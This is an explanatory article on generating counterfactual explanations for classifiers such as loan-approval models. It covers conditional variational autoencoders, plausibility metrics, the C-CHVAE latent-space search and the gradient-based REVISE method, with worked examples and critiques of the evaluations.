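# Conditional autoencoders for model-agnostic counterfactual explanations, and how plausible the results are

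## Counterfactual explanations and conditional autoencoders

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes a changed version of the input, close to the original, for which the decision would have been different. In the standard example, a bank assesses loan applications with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". The classifier refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 a year. The counterfactual explanation is that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* and argued that such an explanation can help a person understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without any account of how the classifier works internally.

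Finding such a sentence is fairly easy, but the nearest input with the desired decision often matches no real person. Since 2019 researchers have tried to fix this with conditional variational autoencoders, neural networks that learn what real data look like given some fixed piece of information, such as an applicant's age. Whether this works depends on which of several competing measures of realism is used, and on how much access to the classifier a method needs.

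### The smallest change that flips the decision

Write $x$ for the applicant's features, $f$ for the trained classifier's score and $y'$ for the score the applicant wants. Wachter and colleagues look for the input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The squared term is a classification loss that grows as the score of $x'$ moves away from the desired score $y'$. The other term is the distance from the original input, and the weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. In practice, one keeps the classifier fixed and solves for $x'$ repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the score is close enough to $y'$. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

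For $d$ they suggest the sum over features of $|x_k - x'_k| / \mathrm{MAD}_k$, where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of its spread. A feature that varies a lot between people can then change more for the same increase in $d$. Minimising a sum of absolute differences also tends to change only a few features, which makes the result easier to explain to an applicant.

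Apart from these scales, the formula contains no information about what real applicants look like, and Wachter and colleagues' own experiment showed the consequences. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from an earlier grade average, an entrance exam score and race (0 for white, 1 for black), then looked for input changes that would bring each student's prediction to the average. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the solutions included race values of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the grade averages went out of range instead, to −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, when the originals were between 2.4 and 3.7. Dividing each difference by the feature's spread brought the grade averages back into range, but race still had to be forced to 0 or 1.

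Repairs of this sort treat one feature at a time, so they cannot catch an impossible combination of values. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) show this in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* with 10,000 points drawn from three round clusters in the plane and a classifier that assigns the desired class wherever the second feature exceeds 6. For points in the lower right cluster, two earlier methods raised the second feature and produced counterfactuals in the upper right corner, where the data-generating process puts no points.

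With images, the same optimisation produces adversarial perturbations, changes that are too slight for a person to notice but switch the label. Wachter and colleagues recognised this connection and concluded that whether a solution comes from a "possible world" matters at least as much as how close it is.

Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, turn that remark into a constraint by minimising the distance subject to a changed decision and to $x'$ lying in a plausible region of the input space. They found three ways of defining this region in the literature. Some papers restrict each feature to its admissible values, as forcing race to 0 or 1 does. Others require inputs that are likely under the data distribution, and autoencoders are used for this. A few accept only actual records or inputs near a typical one.

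Karimi and colleagues also distinguish plausibility from feasibility, which is whether the person could make the change. Their example is a doctoral student from the Middle East who cannot get a US visa for a conference. A student with the same record and a different birthplace is plausible, but this counterfactual is useless as advice because the student cannot change where they were born.

### Levels of access to the classifier

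Methods differ in the access they need to the classifier, and the term "model-agnostic" obscures much of this difference. With query access, a method can only submit inputs of its choice and read the outputs. Karimi and colleagues subdivide query access by whether the service returns only a label or class probabilities. With gradient access, a method can also differentiate the output with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change would raise the score. Decision trees do not allow this because their output changes in steps, and most remote services do not allow it either. Joint training requires even more access because the explanation network and the classifier are trained together, so the method cannot explain a classifier that a bank already uses.

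The term "model-agnostic" is used loosely. "Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box", by Wachter and colleagues, minimises its objective with ADAM, a gradient-based optimiser, so the software needs access to the model's internals even though the applicant does not. A method can also work for every neural network architecture and fail on a random forest. Pawelczyk and colleagues use a stricter definition, calling a method "classifier agnostic" if it combines with any black-box classifier. In practice, such a method needs only query access, and this is the sense of "model-agnostic" that matters to anyone outside the organisation that owns the model.

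Karimi and colleagues doubt that an organisation would give a third party even an interface with unlimited requests, let alone its training data. Access to data matters particularly for model-agnostic methods that use autoencoders, because they need no knowledge of the classifier's internals but must learn from a sample of real records.

### Variational autoencoders

An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an input $x$ into a short vector $z$, the latent code, and a decoder network that reconstructs the input from the code. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, made both networks probabilistic. For each input, their encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every coordinate of the code, which together define a normal distribution $q(z|x)$. The decoder defines a distribution $p(x|z)$ over inputs. The prior $p(z)$, usually a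 standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1), is the distribution assumed for codes before any input is known.

Ideally one would train the model to maximise $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the real data. That requires an integral over all possible codes, which has no workable solution when the decoder is a neural network. Kingma and Welling start instead from the identity

$$\log p(x) = D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big) + \mathcal{L}(x),$$

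where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another and never falls below zero. So $\mathcal{L}(x)$ can never exceed $\log p(x)$. Its name is the evidence lower bound, and it is computable:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation is the reconstruction term. Draw a code from the encoder's distribution and check how probable the decoder makes the original input. For a normal decoder with fixed variance this comes down to the squared reconstruction error with its sign reversed. The divergence is a charge for every departure of the encoder's distribution from the prior. When both are normal, the charge for one coordinate is

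$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

Suppose the encoder places an applicant at $\mu = 1$ with $\sigma = 0.5$. The KL penalty is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25 - 1 + 1.386)$, or about 0.82 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The shifted mean contributes 0.5 nats and the narrower spread contributes the remaining 0.32. An encoder that output exactly the prior would have no penalty, but its codes would carry no information about the applicant. Training settles on an encoding like this one only if it improves reconstruction enough to offset the penalty.

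A random draw has no derivative with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so Kingma and Welling write the draw as $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal. The randomness then comes only from $\varepsilon$, which training does not adjust. In their experiments, one draw per data point was enough with batches of 100.

The divergence term makes the model useful for counterfactuals because it pulls the codes of all training cases into one region around the origin. A code that lies between those of two real applicants then usually, but not always, decodes into something like a third real applicant. A method can therefore change the code slightly and decode it instead of editing the raw features. Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish methods that perturb a code slightly from methods that optimise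 it against the classifier's loss. They warn that the optimisation can move the code outside the region the prior covers. The decoder has had little or no training on such codes, so its output may be as strange as anything in the law-student experiment.

### Adding a condition

An ordinary variational autoencoder learns the distribution of all applicants together. Often one wants the distribution of applicants of a certain kind. Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015), in *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models*, introduced the conditional variational autoencoder, or CVAE, for a problem of this shape in computer vision. Let $c$ stand for the known information and $x$ for what the model has to generate (their own paper writes $x$ for the known part and $y$ for the rest). Their bound is

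$$\log p(x|c) \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x,c)}\big[\log p(x|z,c)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x,c)\,\|\,p(z|c)\big).$$

Sohn and colleagues give the derivation in their supplementary material, repeating the earlier one with every distribution conditioned on $c$. They write $\log p(x|c)$ as a divergence plus a remainder, drop the divergence because it cannot be negative, and split $p(x,z|c)$ into $p(z|c)\,p(x|z,c)$. The encoder and decoder both receive $c$. The prior may also depend on $c$, through its own network, or it may be the same for every condition. Pawelczyk and colleagues take the simpler option in their description of the CVAE for counterfactuals and use a standard normal prior for every condition.

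Sohn and colleagues tested what the latent code adds by giving models part of a handwritten digit and scoring their predictions of the rest. With one quarter of the image known, the CVAE reached a negative log-likelihood of 63.91 on test digits, against 99.75 for an ordinary network (lower is better). With three quarters known, the figures were 20.95 and 25.99. The CVAE's advantage is largest when many completions fit, because the ordinary network can produce only one blurred answer, while the CVAE can produce different sharp ones from different codes. Loan applications are similarly ambiguous, because a 50-year-old can get approval with many combinations of income and debt.

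A counterfactual method can use two different things as the condition $c$. One is the set of immutable features, such as age or sex. The decoder then generates only the remaining features, in combinations usual for people of that age and sex, so the immutable ones stay fixed. But this conditioning does not steer the decoder towards approval, so the method still has to try different codes and query the classifier until the decision changes.

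The CVAE can also be trained with the class itself, "approved" or "refused", as the condition. Encoding a refused applicant, switching the label and decoding then produces a counterfactual. This generation is amortised, because after one round of training each new counterfactual takes a single pass through the network. Age can now change unless the design prevents it, and the classifier may not agree with the new label for a given output. To learn what the classifier approves, the CVAE must be trained on the classifier's own decisions, because the outcomes in the historical records only show what successful applicants looked like.

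### Measuring the result

Validity is the share of proposed counterfactuals for which the classifier gives the desired decision. Every evaluation has to include it, but an adversarial perturbation also counts as valid. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) therefore includes an "oracle score", which multiplies the desired class's probability under the explained model by its probability under a second, independently trained model, so a change that exploits a quirk of one model should score low.

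Closeness is the distance between the original input and its counterfactual, but the formulas vary. The benchmark library *CEL* (2026) combines Euclidean distance for numerical features with a count of changed categories, while *FCx* (2026) negates the average distance so that higher is better. Pawelczyk and colleagues also measure difficulty by how many percentiles of the population a feature has to cross.

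The names for these measures are easy to confuse. Most papers call the distance from the original to the counterfactual "proximity", but one of the plausibility measures below was also called "proximity" in its original paper. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* uses "closeness" for the distance to the nearest training points. The distance to the original does not show whether anyone resembles the counterfactual.

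The most common measure of plausibility, meaning how well a counterfactual fits the distribution of real data, is the local outlier factor (LOF). It compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. *ElliCE* (2026) defines the LOF of a point $x$ using the $k$ data points nearest to it. The reachability distance from $x$ to a neighbour $a$ is the larger of the distance between them and the distance from $a$ to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. The local density of $x$ is one divided by its average reachability distance to these neighbours, and the LOF is the neighbours' average local density divided by that of $x$. A value near 1 is typical, and a higher value marks an outlier.

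Published LOF values need careful reading because the widely used scikit-learn software reverses their sign. *ACE* (2025), which uses that software, discards candidates that score below −1.5, meaning those with an LOF above 1.5. The LOF also depends on the reference points, which *CONFEX* (2025) takes only from the desired class, using 20 neighbours. Because the LOF compares a point's density only with that of its neighbours, a counterfactual in an evenly sparse region passes as typical.

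Laugel, Lesot and colleagues proposed a simpler outlier ratio in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019). It uses $a_0$, the training example nearest to the counterfactual among those that belong to the desired class and that the classifier gets right. The ratio is the counterfactual's distance to $a_0$ divided by the distance from $a_0$ to its own nearest neighbour among those examples.

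Suppose the approved applicants are A, with an income of 45 and a debt of 5 (in thousands of pounds), B with 48 and 9, and C with 60 and 6. A's nearest neighbour is B, at a distance of 5. A counterfactual with an income of 45 and a debt of 2 is 3 away from A, which gives a ratio of 0.6. Another, with an income of 33 and no debt, is 13 away and has a ratio of 2.6. Without B, A's nearest neighbour is C, about 15 away, and the second counterfactual's ratio drops to 0.86 although neither it nor A has moved. Because the ratio is scaled by the distance between a single pair of examples, almost any counterfactual near an isolated $a_0$ looks ordinary by this measure.

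Laugel and colleagues describe the ratio as the LOF with $k = 1$. This holds only for values of 1 and above, because the reachability distance stops the LOF from going lower, whereas the ratio can fall towards zero. For one flower in a two-feature version of the iris data, they found that a method that seeks the closest input of another class produced a counterfactual with a ratio of 0.82. For the same flower, a method that seeks the most confidently classified input within a set distance produced one with a ratio of 12.98.

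A counterfactual can be near real examples and still lie in an isolated region that is an artifact of the classifier. To test for this using connectedness, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example without crossing a decision boundary. Because a black box's decision boundaries are unknown, they replace the path with a chain of points, each less than $\varepsilon$ from the next and all in the desired class. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN finds such chains when its minimum cluster size is set to 2.

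Accurate classifiers can also have pockets. In a toy problem, a random forest of three trees classified 98 per cent of held-out points correctly but had a pocket with no training examples of the pocket's class inside. In the workshop paper, Laugel and colleagues deliberately gave a support vector machine a setting that produces such regions, and 17.8 per cent of the counterfactuals had no connection to real examples.

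The definition's weakness is its dependence on $\varepsilon$, since a large value lets the chain jump over a boundary and a small one breaks chains that ought to hold. Pawelczyk and colleagues also restate the definition more loosely, requiring only the two ends of the chain to share a class, so connectedness scores from different papers may not be comparable.

*CONFEX* also reports a cruder measure, the average distance from the counterfactual to the closest 10 per cent of examples in the desired class. This measure needs no chain and does not depend on a single neighbour. However, it penalises a counterfactual that belongs to a small but genuine group, because most of the 10 per cent will lie outside that group.

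The remaining measures rely on a second trained model. *CEL* fits a neural density estimator and reports the log-likelihood of each counterfactual, so any errors in the estimator affect the score. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) passes the counterfactual through a denoising autoencoder, trained to restore corrupted records, and measures the reconstruction error, which should be higher for inputs unlike the training data.

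Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, use several autoencoders and two scores, IM1 and IM2. IM1 is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the desired class divided by the error of one trained on the original class. IM2 compares the reconstruction from the desired-class autoencoder with the reconstruction from an autoencoder trained on all classes, scaled by the size of the input. Lower values are better for both scores.

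*DA-DGCEx* (2021) shows two cases in which the visibly less realistic counterfactual gets a much lower, and so better, IM1 score, while IM2 ranks the pair correctly. IM1 is a ratio of reconstruction errors, so it can be low simply because the original-class autoencoder reconstructs the counterfactual badly. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of such metrics, cautions that reconstruction quality may differ from class to class. More generally, reconstruction error measures how well an autoencoder can reproduce an input, which is not quite the same as how realistic the input is. This is most problematic when an autoencoder also generated the counterfactual.

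## C-CHVAE: keeping some features fixed and searching the latent space

Pawelczyk and colleagues introduced C-CHVAE, the Counterfactual Conditional Heterogeneous Autoencoder, in the same paper as the cluster experiment in which earlier methods moved applicants into a region with no data. They built it for tabular data, where one record mixes amounts, counts and categories. The autoencoder is conditioned on the immutable features, which stay fixed, so the method searches the latent space for a code that leads to approval.

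### A distribution for each feature

C-CHVAE splits each record $x$ into immutable features $x^p$ (the p stands for "protected") and free features $x^f$. The autoencoder has to learn $p(x^f|x^p)$, the distribution of the free features among people with the same immutable features.

For this Pawelczyk and colleagues adapted the HI-VAE, an autoencoder that Nazabal, Olmos and colleagues proposed in *Handling Incomplete Heterogeneous Data using VAEs* (2018) for databases with mixed columns. An autoencoder for images can use the same kind of distribution for every pixel. In a table, a normal distribution for every column would allow negative incomes and 2.4 late payments. The HI-VAE decoder therefore turns the code $z$ into the parameters of a separate distribution for each column $d$:

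- A positive amount, such as monthly income, has a log-normal distribution. Its logarithm is normal with mean $\mu_d(z)$ and variance $\sigma_d^2(z)$, so the amount itself cannot be negative.
- A count, such as the number of late payments, has a Poisson distribution, $P(k) = \lambda_d(z)^k e^{-\lambda_d(z)}/k!$. If the decoder outputs $\lambda = 2$, the probability of no late payments is 0.135.
- A categorical feature has one score $h_r(z)$ per category, with the first score fixed at zero, and category $r$ has probability $e^{h_r}/\sum_q e^{h_q}$. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67.

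Choosing the right distribution for each feature prevents the out-of-range values that Wachter and colleagues had to correct by hand. Pawelczyk and colleagues recommend a truncated normal or beta distribution for features with both a lower and an upper limit. In one of their experiments, however, they modelled the percentage of a person's accounts that are instalment loans with a log-normal distribution, which allows values above 100.

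Given the latent code, the decoder treats the features as independent and multiplies their probabilities, so any connection between income and debt has to come through the code.

### How the immutable features enter

The prior on the codes is a mixture of normal distributions. It first picks one of $L$ components, each with probability $1/L$, and then draws the code from a normal distribution around that component's mean:

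$$p(s) = \tfrac{1}{L}, \qquad p(z|s) = \mathcal{N}(\mu_s, I).$$

Here $s$ is the component (the paper writes $c$) and $I$ is the identity matrix, so each coordinate of the code has variance 1. Pawelczyk and colleagues wanted similar people to cluster in the latent space, so that a search near one applicant's code would find comparable applicants.

Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the free features given the immutable ones:

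$$\begin{aligned}\log p(x^f|x^p) \ge\; & \mathbb{E}_{q(s,z|x^f,x^p)}\Big[\sum_d \log p(x^f_d|z,s,x^p)\Big] \\ & - \mathbb{E}_{q(s|x^f,x^p)}\Big[D_{KL}\big(q(z|s,x^f,x^p)\,\|\,p(z|s)\big)\Big] \\ & - D_{KL}\big(q(s|x^f,x^p)\,\|\,p(s)\big).\end{aligned}$$

The derivation is the same as for the CVAE, with the pair $(s,z)$ in place of $z$ alone. The divergence for the pair is the sum of two terms, one for the choice of component and one for the position of the code within it. Because the $L$ components are equally likely under the prior, the first term is $\ln L$ minus the entropy of the encoder's distribution over components. With five components, this term is $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, when the encoder assigns an applicant to one of them with certainty. It falls to zero when the encoder spreads its probability evenly over all five, but the component then carries no information.

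Neither $p(s)$ nor $p(z|s)$ depends on the immutable features $x^p$. A 22-year-old and a 60-year-old therefore have the same prior distribution of latent codes, and age can have an effect only through the encoder and the decoder. In the bound, both take age as an input. But when Pawelczyk and colleagues set out the search problem, they write the decoder as a function of the latent code alone. Their released implementation, in the *C-CHVAE* repository, also gives the immutable features only to the encoder.

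This matters more than it might seem. If the decoder depends only on $z$, the trained model's distribution of free features is

$$\sum_s p(s) \int p(z|s) \prod_d p(x^f_d|z)\, dz,$$

and $x^p$ has dropped out. The model then assigns every age the same distribution of incomes and debts, and the bound applies to $\log p(x^f)$ instead of $\log p(x^f|x^p)$. Age still helps to determine where in the latent space the search begins, so a counterfactual found nearby will probably suit the applicant's age. A search that has to go further can arrive at finances typical of someone much older, and the decoder has no information with which to correct this.

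The newer method *FCx* leaves immutable attributes out of generation and copies them back from the original record before querying the classifier. This guarantees that they stay the same, as C-CHVAE also does, but FCx doesn't try to fit the other features to them.

The released networks are also quite simple. Every layer of the decoder in *C-CHVAE* is linear, and the only nonlinearity comes from the fixed functions that keep variances and counts positive and turn logarithms back into amounts. A given step in the latent space therefore changes the mean log-income by the same amount wherever the step starts. If debt typically rises with income up to a point and then falls, the decoder cannot reproduce that pattern.

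### The search

With the autoencoder trained, let $\hat z$ be the applicant's code and $g$ the decoder. C-CHVAE looks for the smallest change $\delta$ to the code that alters the decision:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\big(g(\hat z + \delta),\, x^p\big) \ne f(x^f, x^p).$$

The distance is between codes, so nobody has to decide how many pounds of debt equal one late payment or how far a nurse is from a plumber. Pawelczyk and colleagues regard this as a main advantage over methods that need a distance between raw records. They solve the problem by random sampling:

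1. Encode the applicant's record to obtain $\hat z$, and set the inner radius $r$ to zero.
2. Draw a batch of codes from the shell around $\hat z$ between radius $r$ and radius $r + \Delta r$.
3. Decode each one into free features and attach the applicant's own immutable features.
4. Submit every completed record to the classifier.
5. If any record gets the desired decision, return the one whose code is nearest to $\hat z$.
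6. Otherwise increase $r$ by $\Delta r$ and go back to step 2, but return "none" once the codes leave the range that the training codes cover.

To draw a code, the program generates a vector of standard normal numbers, which points in a random direction, and rescales it to a random length between the two radii. If $\Delta r = 0.5$ and the classifier rejects every candidate within a distance of 0.5, the next batch lies between 0.5 and 1. If the classifier approves twelve of those candidates, the applicant receives the nearest one. A much closer approved candidate probably doesn't exist, because the search found none within 0.5.

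C-CHVAE needs only the label the classifier returns, which is the most restricted form of query access, so it can explain a decision tree as easily as a neural network. The released code draws 1,000 candidates per shell by default, so a search through ten shells submits 10,000 invented applicants to the bank's system to explain one refusal. Karimi and colleagues' doubt that an organisation would allow unlimited queries applies here.

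Step 6 protects against the problem that Kirilenko and colleagues describe, in which a code is so far from the training data that the decoder's output is meaningless. The protection is fairly weak. The algorithm compares a code with the smallest and largest training codes. If it does this for each coordinate, the permitted region is a box that includes the gaps between clusters of applicants.

*C-CHVAE* does not contain even this check. The released code widens the search up to 500 times. At the default step of 0.5, it can reach a distance of 250 from the starting point, in a space where each component of the prior has a standard deviation of 1. The code also differs slightly from the published method in how it chooses among the candidates that change the decision. It takes the one with the smallest sum of absolute differences in standardised free features, which is a distance between raw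 records, of the kind the method was meant to avoid.

*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares C-CHVAE with the natural adversarial example, an attack that uses a generative model to find a realistic input that a classifier gets wrong. The attack minimises $\|\tilde z - \hat z\|$ subject to a changed label. Substituting $\delta = \tilde z - \hat z$ gives C-CHVAE's objective when there are no immutable features and both methods use the same encoder and decoder. In the paper's experiments, the outputs of these two methods also resembled each other more than those of other counterfactual and adversarial methods did. Searching near the data avoids imperceptible pixel noise, but does not by itself make the result useful advice.

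### Measuring difficulty in percentiles

A realistic counterfactual can still demand a great deal of the applicant. For this Pawelczyk and colleagues use the population's percentiles. Let $Q_d(v)$ be the percentage of people whose value for feature $d$ is at most $v$. For an original $x$ and a counterfactual $\tilde x$, the total shift and the maximum shift are

$$\mathrm{TS} = \sum_d |Q_d(\tilde x_d) - Q_d(x_d)|, \qquad \mathrm{MS} = \max_d |Q_d(\tilde x_d) - Q_d(x_d)|,$$

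taken over the free features. The maximum shift comes from Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, who used it to audit lenders' models. An auditor can ask, for instance, how many refused applicants could get approval if no feature may move by more than 50 percentiles.

Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate the two measures with an invented applicant, a 22-year-old without a college degree, who receives suggestions from two methods.

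| Suggestion | Feature | Now | Suggested | Percentiles | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Credit card debt | 5,000 | 3,500 | 55 to 75 | 20 |
| I | Savings | 200 | 600 | 45 to 65 | 20 |
| II | Monthly income | 2,500 | 10,000 | 40 to 95 | 55 |
| II | Loans elsewhere | 5 | 2 | 85 to 65 | 20 |

Suggestion I has a total shift of 40 and a maximum of 20. Suggestion II has a total of 75 and a maximum of 55, because it asks a young person to quadruple their income and overtake more than half of the population. (The smaller debt has the higher percentile, so the example evidently ranks debt from largest to smallest. The size of the shift is the same either way.)

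Percentiles put dollars and loan counts on a common scale, but they measure how common a value is and only indirectly how hard it is to reach. If 90 per cent of borrowers have never paid 90 days late and another 6 per cent have done so once, going from one late payment to none is a shift of only 6 percentiles, even though nobody can undo a late payment. The total shift also counts a pay rise and the lower debt ratio that automatically follows from it as two separate efforts.

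### Synthetic data

Actionable Recourse and Growing Spheres were the two methods that overshot into the empty corner in the three-cluster problem. Both are sparse, meaning they favour changing few features. Actionable Recourse is the integer-programming method of Ustun and colleagues for linear classifiers. Growing Spheres samples in widening shells around the original record, and differs in principle from C-CHVAE's search only in the space where the shells lie.

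C-CHVAE put most of its counterfactuals inside clusters of real data. The learned codes formed three groups, one per cluster, and the counterfactuals' codes were mostly in the two groups whose clusters lie near the decision boundary. A refused point in the lower right therefore had to change both features to join a cluster, which is a larger change than the sparse methods proposed. Pawelczyk and colleagues show this clustering only in plots and claim it only for "most" counterfactuals, so some presumably fell between clusters.

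Their other synthetic problem is the only one with a categorical feature. They placed points along two interlocking half-circles, rounded the coordinates, and treated the second as a feature with 19 categories. This made the data very fragmented, and many combinations never occur. Growing Spheres returned counterfactuals in all the categories, Actionable Recourse only in the 1st and 9th, and C-CHVAE in the 1st, 9th and 19th. This suggests that using a learned distribution can be more selective than blind sampling but less narrow than a linear optimiser, though the plots show only 25 counterfactuals per method.

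### Credit data

Pawelczyk and colleagues then used two standard credit data sets. Give Me Some Credit records whether a borrower got into financial distress within two years, and its immutable features were age and number of dependants. HELOC contains credit reports of US homeowners who applied for a credit line secured on their home, and the classifier predicts whether they will repay it. The immutable features here were the age of the oldest account, the average age of all accounts and an external risk estimate.

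On Give Me Some Credit, C-CHVAE had the best plausibility scores, leading by up to 20 percentage points on the local outlier factor (LOF). The LOF results are percentages because the evaluation classifies each counterfactual as an outlier or not, using a threshold that the released function sets to mark 1 per cent of the reference examples as outliers. On HELOC, C-CHVAE led on both the outlier score and connectedness at every parameter setting that the researchers tried. Because the LOF uses real records and not the autoencoder's own reconstructions, it avoids the circularity that can affect reconstruction-based scores.

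C-CHVAE's realistic counterfactuals required larger changes. On Give Me Some Credit, their total and maximum shifts were higher than those of Actionable Recourse and Growing Spheres. Those two methods had almost identical plausibility scores. On HELOC, the difference was mainly in the maximum shift. This fits the cluster experiment, where counterfactuals had to go past the nearest point on the boundary to reach a populated region.

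Whether the extra effort is worth it depends partly on how long the classifier will stay in use. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, considered the common case where several classifiers fit the same data almost equally well. They proved that, when the classifier is fixed, counterfactuals from methods that seek well-populated regions take more effort to reach than those from sparse methods. In their experiments, though, the counterfactuals from populated regions were more likely to remain valid under the alternative classifiers. An applicant who makes the smallest sufficient change may still be refused if the bank has since switched to an equally accurate model.

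The connectedness result is less informative than the LOF result. Laugel and colleagues devised the measure to detect isolated pockets of the desired class. The function in *C-CHVAE* adds the counterfactual to a set of correctly classified training examples, runs DBSCAN and checks whether the counterfactual falls outside every cluster. When the minimum cluster size is 2, this amounts to checking whether any training example lies within $\varepsilon$ of the counterfactual. The function never runs the classifier on points between the counterfactual and that example, so it would not detect a decision boundary there.

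C-CHVAE, Actionable Recourse and Growing Spheres all explained logistic regression models, whose desired class is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A straight line within that side joins any two of its points, so the class had no isolated pockets. The experiment therefore measured the same thing, closeness to real borrowers, in two slightly different ways.

A plausible record may also be impossible to attain. In both data sets, the free features include facts about the past. C-CHVAE can change how many times a borrower has paid 90 days late, and in HELOC it can change a variable for the worst delinquency a person has ever had, which no future behaviour can improve. The external risk estimate stays fixed, even though the credit history it presumably depends on can change. These problems come from the choice of which features to leave free, so a better autoencoder would not correct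 them.

### The evidence for "any classifier"

Pawelczyk and colleagues present C-CHVAE as compatible with all classifiers, whereas Actionable Recourse handles only linear ones. Their appendix shows that they tested it on both credit data sets with only one type of classifier, logistic regression with an $\ell_2$ penalty. They chose a linear model so that they could include Actionable Recourse in the comparison. The threshold at 6 in the cluster experiment is also a linear boundary.

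HCLS, a competing method that looks for the most confidently classified input within a set limit on changes, needs a support vector machine. On Give Me Some Credit, a linear version had not converged after several hours, so Pawelczyk and colleagues switched to one with a Gaussian kernel, the only non-linear classifier in the credit experiments. HCLS had the worst plausibility scores on this dataset, but it was applied to a different model from the other methods, so its result is hard to compare with theirs. It also requires the user to specify the direction in which each feature may move, and the researchers suspect that this contributed to its poor scores.

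The test of the model's handling of mixed feature types was similarly limited. All the free features in the credit data were amounts or counts, with log-normal or Poisson distributions, so the categorical likelihood was used only in the half-circle problem. The mixture prior had five components on Give Me Some Credit but only one on HELOC, where it was therefore an ordinary normal distribution. C-CHVAE's clear lead on HELOC cannot have come from the clustering that the mixture was meant to provide.

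A search that uses only predicted labels will run on any classifier, so none of this counts against the design. The released code has options for a random forest and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) later ran C-CHVAE on random forests and logistic regression, and found that on most tasks it succeeded often and returned counterfactuals close to the original.

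In *Simple Steps to Success*, C-CHVAE instead failed on some tasks because the immutable and free features were strongly related. The paper attributes these failures to the encoding and decoding steps and advises users to choose their data sets carefully, adding that such relations are often discriminatory. This is a problem for a method designed to keep immutable features fixed. If sex strongly predicts income in the training data, conditioning on sex limits a woman's counterfactuals to incomes that women in the data have earned, and approval may require an income outside that range.

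### REVISE: following gradients instead of sampling

At about the same time, Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, proposed REVISE, which also moves through the latent space of an autoencoder but uses the classifier's gradient to choose the direction. With $G$ for the decoder, $\ell$ for the classification loss and $d$ for a distance between records, it minimises

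$$\ell\big(f(G(z)),\, 1\big) + \lambda\, d\big(x, G(z)\big)$$

over codes $z$. This is essentially Wachter and colleagues' objective with the raw record replaced by a decoded one. REVISE encodes the applicant, takes small steps that lower the objective, and stops as soon as the decoded record crosses the decision boundary.

Each step computes the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to the record, then uses the chain rule to propagate it back through the decoder to the code. One such derivative replaces a batch of perhaps 1,000 random trials, so REVISE can search a large latent space with much less computation than C-CHVAE. But REVISE requires access to gradients. Although the paper's title includes the term "black-box", Joshi and colleagues restrict the method to differentiable classifiers, which excludes the random forests that C-CHVAE can handle.

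The version of REVISE for ordinary classifiers also has no mechanism for immutable features. Joshi and colleagues introduce conditioning only in a variant for causal models, which they tested on records of twin births with the child's sex and birth month held fixed. *An Explainable Gaussian Process Auto-encoder for Tabular Data* (2025) nevertheless reports, in a comparison with fixed features, a validity of 0.98 for both REVISE and C-CHVAE, against 0.74 for Wachter and colleagues' method.

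For their credit experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained an HI-VAE on a public data set of credit card clients and explained predictions that a client would default the following month. For a linear classifier, REVISE changed a median of nine features, whereas the sparsest solutions of Actionable Recourse changed two. Some of REVISE's changes probably come from reconstruction error rather than from the search for a counterfactual. As the weight $\lambda$ rose from 0.00001 to 10, the average movement in the latent space grew about seventyfold, from 0.0067 to 0.477, yet the average distance between original and counterfactual stayed at about 3,607. Most likely, the autoencoder reconstructs records imperfectly, so that decoding an applicant's own code already produces a somewhat different record. C-CHVAE also compares an original record with a decoded one, so reconstruction error may contribute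 to some of its large percentile shifts too.

Joshi and colleagues also used REVISE to look for bias in two classifiers of hair colour. They changed photographs from black to blond hair or the reverse, and checked whether a separate gender classifier changed its output in the process. It did in 43 per cent of cases for one hair classifier and 17 per cent for the other. According to the main text, the first was trained only on black-haired men and blond women, but in the appendix the two training sets are swapped, so the result is difficult to interpret.

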